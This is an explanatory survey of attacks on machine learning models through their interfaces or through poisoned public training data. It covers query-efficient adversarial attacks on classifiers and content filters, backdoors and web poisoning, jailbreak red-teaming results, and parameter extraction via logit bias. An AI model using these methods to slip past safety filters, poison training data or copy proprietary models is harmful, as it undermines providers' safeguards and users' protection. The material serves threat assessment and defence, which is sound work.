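# Attacking a machine learning model through its interface or through its public training data

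## Two ways to reach a model: its interface and its public training data

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. One example is a spam filter, which sorts messages into two classes. Another is a large language model, which continues a text and which a company may sell as a chat assistant. People outside the company can influence a language model without breaking into anything. They can send it inputs, as any customer does, or put text on the public web, where the company may collect it and train its next model on it.

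In an interface-only attack, the attacker can only send inputs to a deployed model and see its outputs. Data poisoning means changing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Stealing an engineer's password and copying files off a server is neither. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, also leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

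### From web page to answer

Most of the text used to train a large language model comes from a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training collection, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Outsiders can influence what a crawl collects, because a site's owner decides what appears on it and whether strangers may add to it. Owners can also turn crawlers away with a robots.txt file (a posted request to automated visitors), limits on automated traffic or legal terms.

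Whoever prepares the collection then strips menus and layout from the saved pages and filters the remaining text. The filters that Graf and colleagues took from Dolma 3 first drop documents by simple rules, such as a list of blocked addresses or a limit on repetition. They then drop documents that do not look like English, and finally those that a quality classifier scores too low. Outsiders cannot change these steps, but they can study the filters that some developers publish.

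The next step is pretraining, in which the model is first trained on this very large text collection to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers also known as weights), which is more text than anyone can read through. Outsiders take no part in the training run, but whatever got past the filters affects the model at this stage.

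Post-training further trains the pretrained model to turn it into an assistant or agent. Some people write ideal answers, others compare the model's replies and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model on these answers and comparisons. These datasets are far smaller and more carefully made than the crawl, but the developer may recruit many people to produce them, each of whom can influence the training data.

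When the company deploys the model, it either releases the weights, so that anyone can download and alter them, or keeps them and offers the model as a service. Users then reach the model through a chat page or a programming interface, which lets another program send the inputs. A query is one input together with its output. A different firm may build a product on the model by adding standing instructions (a system prompt), a document search or tools. Anyone who writes a page that the product fetches can then reach the model too.

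Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building. So anyone assessing a product built on another company's model can test the interface themselves, but mostly depends on what the developer tells them about the training data.

### The division of 2006

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguished attacks on training from attacks on the finished model. Its example was an intrusion detection system, a program that learns from network traffic to tell normal activity from break-ins. The paper calls an attack causative if it changes what the system learns through its training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and probes the finished system, or analyses it offline, to get information.

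They combined this division with two others. Attacks range from targeted, where the attacker wants one particular intrusion to get through, to indiscriminate, where any intrusion will do. An integrity attack gets an intrusion classed as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes unusable. An attacker who gradually trains the detector to accept a known exploit is mounting a targeted, causative integrity attack. One who makes it reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrators switch it off is mounting a causative availability attack. Searching for any intrusion that the trained detector misses is exploratory and indiscriminate.

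Several of the same researchers later carried out causative attacks. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. In a narrower version of the attack, they kept chosen messages from reaching a victim. That 1% is a poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. A poison rate is hard to interpret without its unit. For language models, researchers count either tokens or documents, and documents vary so much in length that the two rates can differ widely.

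In 2006, an attacker had one way in, because a detector learned from the same network traffic it classified, and a spam filter learned from the same mail it filtered. Barreno and colleagues saw a particular danger in systems that keep learning while in use, since an attacker can steer the change and may do so too gradually for anyone to notice. With a language model, the training data and the input are separate, because the company trains the model mainly on text from the web and customers send it something else. An assessor now has to ask where the attacker gets in as well as when the attack takes effect, which makes four cases.

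| Where the attacker gets in | Takes effect in training | Takes effect at answer time |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Mixed case: the developer trains on what users typed | Interface-only attack: crafted inputs to the finished model |
| Public web | Data poisoning: planted text passes through crawl and filters into the training data | Mixed case: the deployed model takes in a planted page while answering |

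An attack "takes effect" when the attacker's text acts on the model. The harm from poisoning appears only later, when somebody uses the trained model. The main cases are crafted inputs and poisoned web pages, and they differ most in how many people they affect. A crafted input changes the answers in the attacker's own conversation, while a poisoned model gives its changed answers to everyone who uses it. The developer may have to retrain the model from scratch to stop this.

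A backdoor straddles the two columns. It is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a certain trigger, a text or pattern, is in the input. For systems that classify or score, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. With a public chat assistant I would not lean on that requirement for comfort

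Someone other than the attacker can supply the trigger. Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who makes a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that ordinary users who type those phrases get nothing useful on those topics.

### Control and knowledge

The 2025 edition of AI 100-2 sorts attackers by what they control. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of training data, model parameters, test inputs or source code; query access; and "label limit", a restriction on attackers who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative systems, they list four: training data control, query access, model control and resource control. Model control here means changing the parameters through a public fine-tuning service or openly released weights. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model takes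 in while running.

An interface-only attacker has only query access. A web attacker controls a small part of the training data, and gains resource control without any extra work as soon as the developer connects the model to a web search that returns the attacker's page.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a public draft of a successor to the 2025 edition, open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents (systems in which a language model acts through tools) and adds an index of attacks on them. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", a usage that Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces to an executive order of September 2026.

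Attackers can be classified by what they know, separately from what they control. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary three grades. White-box attackers know the model's architecture and can access the model or its training data, grey-box attackers have part of this knowledge, and black-box attackers use the public interface as legitimate users would. Black-box access therefore covers a model's inputs and outputs but not its weights, code or training data, and every customer of a hosted model has it.

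Such a customer may still know a lot about the model. Barreno and colleagues assumed, as is standard practice in security, that everyone knows the learning algorithm. They explained that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary separates accepted from rejected inputs might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes.

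### What the interface returns

Interfaces also differ in how much each query reveals. Suppose a filter gives a message a spam score of 0.91 and, after the sender changes one word, 0.88. The filter still blocks the message, but the sender now knows that the change helped. A filter that returns only the label "spam" would have given the same reply both times, and the sender would learn that a change helped only when it changed the label.

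Language models return text, which is rich in content but includes no such number. Some programming interfaces also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens. Vassilev and colleagues also count the settings a caller can adjust, such as temperature (how random the choice of each token is) and logit bias (which makes particular tokens more or less likely), and whether the service returns several alternative answers.

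Withholding scores makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. In automated red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, one model writes the attacks and another scores the target's replies, which provides a substitute for the withheld scores. This requires only query access to each model.

### Who can change a page

Web attackers differ in which pages they can change and in how much they know about where those pages end up.

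Page owners need nobody's permission to put poisoned text on their own pages, and some site operators already serve it to crawlers on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools they use: Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service with a public feed, and Iocaine and Nepenthes, two "tarpits" that keep crawlers busy with generated text. A shared feed matters because many owners can serve it, whereas a single owner's pages make up a tiny part of any crawl.

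Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, and anyone who wants the data downloads whatever those addresses hold that day. If a domain on the list has lapsed, whoever buys it can replace the content. Unlike an ordinary site owner, the buyer knows in advance that people building training sets will download what is there.

Anyone can edit a shared page such as a Wikipedia article, and developers are known to use Wikipedia as training data. But other editors can undo an edit, and Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues.

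Attackers who post comments don't own the sites they post on and depend on each site's moderation, but they can use software to post on a great many sites. Graf and colleagues compare this to propaganda run through networks of automated accounts, with crawlers in place of human readers. Their attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's code, data or weights, but can test a draft against published filters. The most important measure for such an attacker is the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempt to plant text on a web page puts that text into the final training set. Graf and colleagues estimate it at about 0.13% for comments.

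### What to record about an attacker

"A malicious user" or "a hostile website" is too vague a description to support an estimate of risk. For each attacker, an assessor should write down:

- The goal. It may be a wrong output, a forbidden output, a copy of the model or a lasting change for all users. The goal often settles the route: copying a hosted model takes queries, while a lasting change for everyone has to pass through training. A copy may serve as a surrogate model, one that the attacker trains or obtains to stand in for the target, and a common way to make one is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The goal also fixes what an attack success rate measures, since this is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs.
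- Access. For an interface, this means what it returns, which settings callers can change and whether they can fine-tune the model. For the web, it means whether the attacker owns the page, has bought it, edits it or comments on it.
- Knowledge, including anything the developer has published about the architecture, the data sources or the filters.
- Money. Interface attackers pay for queries and perhaps for extra accounts; web attackers pay for domains, hosting or the means to post in bulk.
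- Time. An interface attacker can see a result within the same session. Planted text has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, and the attacker sets the date of none of them.
- Feedback. Every query tells an interface attacker something, though a run of similar queries also gives the defender material for stateful detection, which compares a query with earlier ones instead of judging it alone. Web attackers work nearly blind until a model comes out. In the online discussions that *Anti-AI in the Wild* covers, 11 threads assert that the tools' output gets past the filters on pretraining data, and 16 expect the filters to remove it.

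## How many queries an interface attack needs

Researchers usually rate an interface-only attack by the number of queries it makes before it succeeds. They developed this measure on image classifiers, where a program can check whether an attack has worked. Success is harder to define with language models, and developers more often report how many hours skilled testers worked.

### A small change and a different label

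A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. It returns a score for every class, and its label is the class with the highest score. Given an image x, the attacker looks for an adversarial example, which is a second image x′ that lies within a set distance ε of x but that the model labels differently. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label and usually takes many more queries.

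Papers measure the distance in two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 0.05 lets each colour value move by about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a limit on it allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the image stays almost the same.

An attacker who sees the scores can follow progress through the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label:

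L(x′) = f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′), taken over all k ≠ y

Here y is the original label and f_k(x′) is the score for class k. The margin is positive while the model keeps the original label and falls below zero when the label changes. The attack searches for the lowest margin within the distance limit.

### Searching with scores

Someone who holds the model's weights can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes as each colour value changes. An attacker who has only the interface must estimate it. The simplest method is finite differences, in which the attacker queries the model with one value raised by a small amount h, queries it again with that value lowered by h instead, and divides the difference between the two margins by 2h. This takes two queries per value. An image of 224 x 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, so the attacker needs 301,056 queries to estimate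 the full gradient, which gives the direction of only one step.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) does the same calculation for Inception-v3, an image classifier with a larger input of 299 x 299 pixels, and gets 536,406 queries per step. A targeted attack can need hundreds of steps. *ZOO* avoids most of these queries by estimating and changing only a small batch of values at a time, and by trying the more important parts of the image first.

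Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019). At that rate, 301,056 queries take 2 hours and 47 minutes. A commercial filter for indecent images charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). At that price, one gradient costs a little over $700. The same paper describes a way to get a usable direction with far fewer queries.

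The method estimates the gradient by changing the whole image at once instead of measuring each pixel value separately. It adds faint random noise to the image, queries the model, then subtracts the same noise from the original and queries again. The estimate moves towards the noise pattern if adding it gave the wanted class a higher score than subtracting it, and away from the pattern if the score was lower. Averaging over a number of patterns gives a rough gradient. The attacker takes a small step along it, trims back any pixel value that has moved too far from the original, and repeats. A rough gradient is enough because later steps correct the errors of earlier ones.

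Ilyas and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images and a randomly chosen target label for each. When the attacker could see all the scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. Estimating one full gradient of the same network by finite differences takes about 46 times as many queries.

Random search does not use a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, and every change uses nearly the full distance allowed. The shape matters because many image classifiers slide small square filters across the picture, and a square patch of altered pixels completely fills more of these filters than the same number of scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, another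 standard classifier, the attack took 73 queries on average with uniformly coloured squares and 401 with scattered changes that had an independent random sign for every value.

The attack with squares needed a median of only 11 queries on ResNet-50. The average is much higher because a few difficult images take hundreds or thousands of queries. Both figures exclude images on which the attack failed within its limit of 10,000 queries. On a third network, VGG-16-BN, the median was 1, because the vertical stripes the attack starts with were enough for at least half of the images.

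The following results all concern Inception-v3 and allow each colour value to change by at most 0.05.

| Attack | What the interface returns | Goal | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions (2018) | All scores | Chosen wrong label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Random directions (2018) | Top label and its score | Chosen wrong label | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Random directions (2018) | Top label only | Chosen wrong label | 90% | 2.7 million |
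| Square Attack (2019) | All scores | Any wrong label | 99.7% | 24 |

Much of the drop from 11,550 to 24 queries comes from the easier goal rather than a better method. SignHunter, an earlier untargeted attack, is a fairer comparison, with a median of 95 queries on the same network. The first three rows show how much the scores help an attacker, because the goal stays the same while the interface returns less.

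### Searching with labels only

Without scores, an attacker who starts from the original image learns almost nothing from small changes. The 2.7 million queries in the table come from an attack in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to approximate the missing score. They added random noise to an image many times and measured the share of noisy copies that kept the wanted label, which multiplied the number of queries each step needed.

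A better approach is to start with an image that the model already labels wrongly, such as pure noise, and bring it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a method that does this, the Boundary Attack. Each round first moves the image sideways at random, keeping its distance to the original constant, and then slightly towards the original. The attacker keeps a move only if the label is still wrong. The image therefore moves along the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with the original label from all others. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the program shortens them.

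The attack took about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50 to get as close as it could to the original image. An attacker rarely needs to get that close. In a targeted example by Brendel and colleagues, people could clearly recognise a tiger cat after roughly 10,000 queries, while the model still labelled the picture a dalmatian.

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, uses the queries that the Boundary Attack discards. It begins with a binary search along the line between the wrongly labelled image and the original. The attacker queries an equal blend of the two, then continues in whichever half of the line contains the change of label. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then tries small random changes to the image at the boundary. Adding up the changes that keep the wrong label and subtracting those that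 lose it gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the boundary into wrongly labelled territory. A step in that direction moves the image off the boundary, so the attacker can run another binary search towards the original, which usually ends closer to it than the last one did.

The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original image that each attack reached on 100 images with ResNet-50, when any wrong label counted as success.

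| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

For an image of this size, a distance of 9.75 means a typical change of about 6 steps out of 255 in each colour value. Label-only attacks have no natural end point, because further queries keep shrinking the change to the image. Saying that an attack takes 1,000 queries is therefore of little use without the distance it reached.

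Later attacks needed even fewer queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured RayS, a label-only attack for the ℓ∞ distance, which took 328 queries to bring the median change on ResNet-50 down to 8/255, or about 0.03. Square Attack used a median of 11 queries on a ResNet-50 with the looser limit of 0.05. A defender who hides the scores can expect to raise the number of queries an untargeted attack needs from tens to hundreds, which one person with a script can still easily send.

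### Distorting the scores

Some services have to return scores because customers use them, for instance to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. The defender can then leave the label unchanged and falsify the scores enough to mislead an attacker's search. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, February 2026) shows how to get round the leading earlier defence of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), and proposes a new one.

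AAA divides the range of possible margins into intervals. Within each interval, the first version shows the attacker a margin that rises as the true margin falls, so an attacker who searches for lower values moves the wrong way. The obvious counter is to search for higher values. A second version mixes rising and falling stretches along a smooth wave, and its designers considered it safe against this counter. Fu and colleagues defeated both versions by searching for lower values until progress stopped, then for higher values until it stopped again, and continuing to alternate. This works because one of the two directions is right at each point on any smooth curve.

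Dashed Line Defense divides the curve into intervals. Within each one, it alternates in narrow bands between an upper line, on which a better image looks better, and a lower line, on which a better image looks worse. With the paper's settings, a true margin of 5.1 appears as about 5.4, while a true margin of 5.0 appears as 0.3. An attacker who moves from the first to the second seems to have made great progress. But the attacker then rejects a much better image, because its true margin of 2 appears as 3.2. Reversing the search doesn't help, because the lines then trap the attacker in the same way.

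For a randomised version of the defence, Fu and colleagues proved a limit on the chance of success for an attacker who only ever accepts lower values. If the original image has a true margin of at least τ, the length of an interval, that chance is at most p raised to the power ⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, however many queries the attacker makes. Here p is the probability that a margin falls on the upper line, and ε is a bound on how far one step can move the margin, not the distance limit. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, for example, the power is 11 and the chance is below 1 in 2,000. The proof does not cover attackers who use a different search rule.

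The experiments therefore include other rules. "Exploring" accepts a worse-looking image with a fixed probability, and "annealing" does so with a probability that declines over time. The table shows the share of 1,000 images that RegNet-Y, one of three classifiers tested, still labelled correctly after 2,500 queries of Square Attack.

| Search rule | No defence | AAA, first version | AAA, second version | Dashed Line Defense |
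|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept lower values only | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Exploring | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |
| Alternating directions | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |

An attacker can try all four rules, so the lowest figure in each column matters most. For Dashed Line Defense, that figure is 66.3% of labels correct, against 41.5% and 17.5% for the two versions of AAA. But the 66.3% comes from annealing, which is slow even against an undefended model, where it leaves 61.5% correct. The defence's main effect is to deprive the attacker of the fast search. These figures don't cover attacks that use far more than 2,500 queries.

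The defence has two further limits. First, Fu and colleagues tested it only against variants of Square Attack, using search rules they chose themselves. They justify the choice of attack by citing a 2025 benchmark that ranked it the strongest score-based attack, but AAA's second version also looked safe until someone thought of a new search rule. Second, the defence never changes a label, so it does nothing against an attacker who ignores the scores. RayS needed only 328 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, and it would receive exactly the same labels with the defence switched on. Distorting scores can at best make an interface as hard to attack as one that returns only labels, and a service that doesn't need to return scores can get the same protection by omitting them.

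### Queries that the defender flags

These counts treat all queries as equally expensive, which is reasonable if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each. It is a poor description of a filter that looks for forbidden content. A social network that receives an ordinary holiday photograph simply posts it. If its filter catches an indecent image, the network may suspend the account that uploaded it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose a cost with two parts:

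cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter classes as bad, c₀ is the base cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of each flagged query.

They counted both kinds for existing label-only attacks on ResNet-50, treating the image's original class as the forbidden one. The first four rows show how many queries were needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10, and the last two show how many were needed for an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

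| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ∞) | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 |

For each of the six attacks, at least about half of the queries set off the filter. The attacks rank the same by flagged queries as by total queries. The ranking changes only when someone redesigns an attack to make fewer flagged queries.

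Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by replacing the binary search, in which about half of the queries land on the forbidden side and get flagged. They compare the task to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With a single egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks. Similarly, an attacker can start on the harmless side and approach the boundary in tiny steps, so that only the last query gets flagged. To find the boundary to within a thousandth of the line, binary search takes about 10 queries, of which 5 are flagged. The step-by-step search takes up to 1,000 queries, of which 1 is flagged. Using coarse steps first and then fine steps takes around 63 queries, of which 2 are flagged.

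OPT, the worst attack in the table by either count, gained most from this. Its redesigned version reached the same distance with 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953, but the number of harmless queries rose about 350-fold, to roughly 1.7 million. Which attack is cheaper depends on how much more a flagged query costs than a harmless one. If it costs 1,000 times as much, HopSkipJump is cheaper, at the equivalent of 955 flagged queries against about 2,360 for OPT. If it costs 10,000 times as much, OPT is cheaper, at about 850 against 953.

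Both ratios are plausible. Meta's published rules at the time imposed a one-day restriction after seven violations, while Facebook accepted albums of 1,000 photographs. From such policies, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the ratio at between 1,000 and 10,000. The estimate is an informed guess, since it relies on published rules and assumes that new accounts are the attacker's main expense. It also leaves out stateful detection, for which 1.7 million nearly identical images would be an obvious target.

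RayS gives the attacker a better trade-off between flagged queries and total queries. In a test with 200 pictures on a commercial filter for indecent images, the ordinary version made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the redesigned version made 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes to the pictures were visible, but the pictures were still recognisably indecent. This filter was much harder to fool than the research models, probably because a real service accepts only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, which rules out the very fine adjustments these attacks rely on.

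Score-based attacks look much worse by this measure. They start from the forbidden image itself and stop as soon as the label changes, so the filter flags every query except the last. Square Attack's median of 24 queries on Inception-v3 would mean 23 violations, enough to use up three accounts under the same rules. An attacker can instead prepare the image on a surrogate model and send the target only the finished image. This risks at most one flagged query per image but fails more often, because the two models do not make all the same mistakes.

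The count of flagged queries is more useful to a defender in practice than the total, because the defender controls the consequences of being flagged. Stricter rules on repeated violations, or accounts that are harder to open, make every attack in the table more difficult without changing the model.

### Hours and attempts against language models

User prompts and prompt injection through web pages do not change the model's weights, so their effect ends with the session. But an attacker who finds a way past the safeguards can publish it, and others can use it until the developer blocks it.

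The results for classifiers apply only partly to language models. An attacker writing to a chat assistant has no original input to stay close to, so there is no distance limit. Checking whether the attack worked takes more than comparing two labels, because somebody has to judge whether the reply contains what the safeguards should have held back and is correct and detailed enough to be useful. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. The success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

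Testers look above all for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal one works for most forbidden questions in a field, so an attacker can develop it once and reuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at the AI developer Anthropic, which had added separate classifiers to screen its model's inputs and outputs. Over about two months, 183 outside participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the system, and none found a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week in February 2025. In an estimated 3,700 hours, 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge,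 one with a universal jailbreak.

Three thousand hours among 183 people is about 16 hours each. That is some evidence of how many different ideas the system withstood, but much weaker evidence of what one expert could do in a year. The second test took only slightly more total hours and had a different outcome, but both the system and the participants had changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long its experts took to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), finding a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one. Better safeguards therefore increased the time required about fortyfold, though the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

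In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a successor to its earlier classifiers that needs less compute. Testers made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. They averaged more than 100 attempts an hour, a pace that a provider could notice in ordinary use.

The distinction between flagged and unflagged queries also matters when effort is measured in hours. A tester whose account stays open after hundreds of blocked requests can learn from each refusal, while a real customer may lose access after a few. The measured hours may therefore understate the effort a real attacker needs, but they overstate it when the attacker starts from a published jailbreak. To interpret a figure in hours, an assessor needs to know whether blocked requests had consequences for the testers, what the testers knew at the start, and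 how complete an answer had to be to count as a success.

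## What queries reveal about a model, and what a copy is good for

An interface attacker can also use queries to learn how the model works. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to recover its parameters or to build another model that behaves like it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for a copy. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some task, and fidelity if it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, including the original's mistakes. Accuracy is enough for an attacker who wants a free substitute, but one looking for inputs that the original gets wrong needs fidelity.

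### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in commercial use. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of d inputs, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. An attacker who sends x and receives p knows everything in this equation except the d weights and b. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries recover every parameter if none of the equations follows from the others.

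Suppose a spam filter has two inputs, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The attacker doesn't know these values and sends three queries.

| Query x | Returned p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + b |

The first row gives b = 0.498. Subtracting this from the other two rows gives w₁ = 2.000 and w₂ = −0.996. The small errors come from rounding p to three decimals. Rounding more coarsely doesn't protect this filter much. If p is rounded to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the attacker gets w = (1.79, −0.81) and b = 0.41, and the line that separates spam from other mail hardly moves.

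In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic regressions this way with an average of 41 queries and a maximum of 113. At Google's minimum price for such queries at the time, that cost less than $0.10. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not the amount of training data, so an attacker may need only a hundred queries to copy a model whose owner paid for a huge dataset.

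A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of tests, has no such equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value in each reply to identify the branch where the input had ended up. By changing one input at a time and noting where the confidence value changed, they worked out the tests. They needed 1,150 queries to copy a tree trained on credit data and hosted by BigML, a commercial service. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. They had trained the target models themselves, so no real customer lost anything.

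With neural networks, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to fit the parameters numerically. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test data. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed on 98.17% of test data but only 94.32% of random inputs. A copy can therefore match the original more closely on ordinary inputs than on unusual ones.

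Hiding the scores makes extraction slower. In the spam example, an attacker who received just a label for the query (0, 0) would learn only that b is positive. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### The last layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of parameters, and an attacker can send them only whole tokens, which rules out the tiny numerical changes to the input that earlier attacks on neural networks relied on. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output and recovered only the final layer.

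Just before producing a token, a language model condenses the prompt into a list of h numbers called the hidden state, where h is the model's width. The final layer is a matrix W with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state gives each token a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the Llama models that Carlini and colleagues mention have widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, where h is the width, so at most h lists can be linearly independent. If the width were 2, any third list would be a combination of the first two, however many tokens it covered. An attacker can collect lists for random prompts until new ones are only combinations of those already collected.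 The number of independent lists is then the width.

Rounding errors make this count inexact, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The same calculation yields the final layer multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. Queries can't identify this matrix, because transforming the hidden state and adjusting the final layer to undo the transformation would leave the outputs exactly the same.

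No commercial interface returned full lists of logits. But OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let callers add a logit bias to tokens of their choice. A large bias B on four tokens brought them into the top five next to R, the token that would normally have come first. If y is a returned log probability and z a logit, then for each of the four tokens i:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

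The constant that turns logits into log probabilities is the same for both tokens, so it cancels when one log probability is subtracted from the other. The attacker therefore learned four logits relative to R from each query and could work through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

OpenAI gave permission for a test on its own models and confirmed that the recovered widths were right.

| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the final layer |
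|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same leak and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Their measurements pointed to a value between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would push the measured value up. From the width, they guessed that the model used around 7 billion parameters at a time. If both guesses are right, the final layer holds about 6% of those parameters. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because the steps in between are not linear.

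Google changed its interface after receiving advance notice of the attack, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, an OpenAI user noticed that logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. A post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains that such limits make the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. An attacker can still raise the bias on a token until the model picks it, and the bias required shows how far the token was behind the model's first choice. The best version of this method needs 3.7 queries per logit, up from a quarter of a query before the change. Anthropic, which had never offered logit bias, was not exposed.

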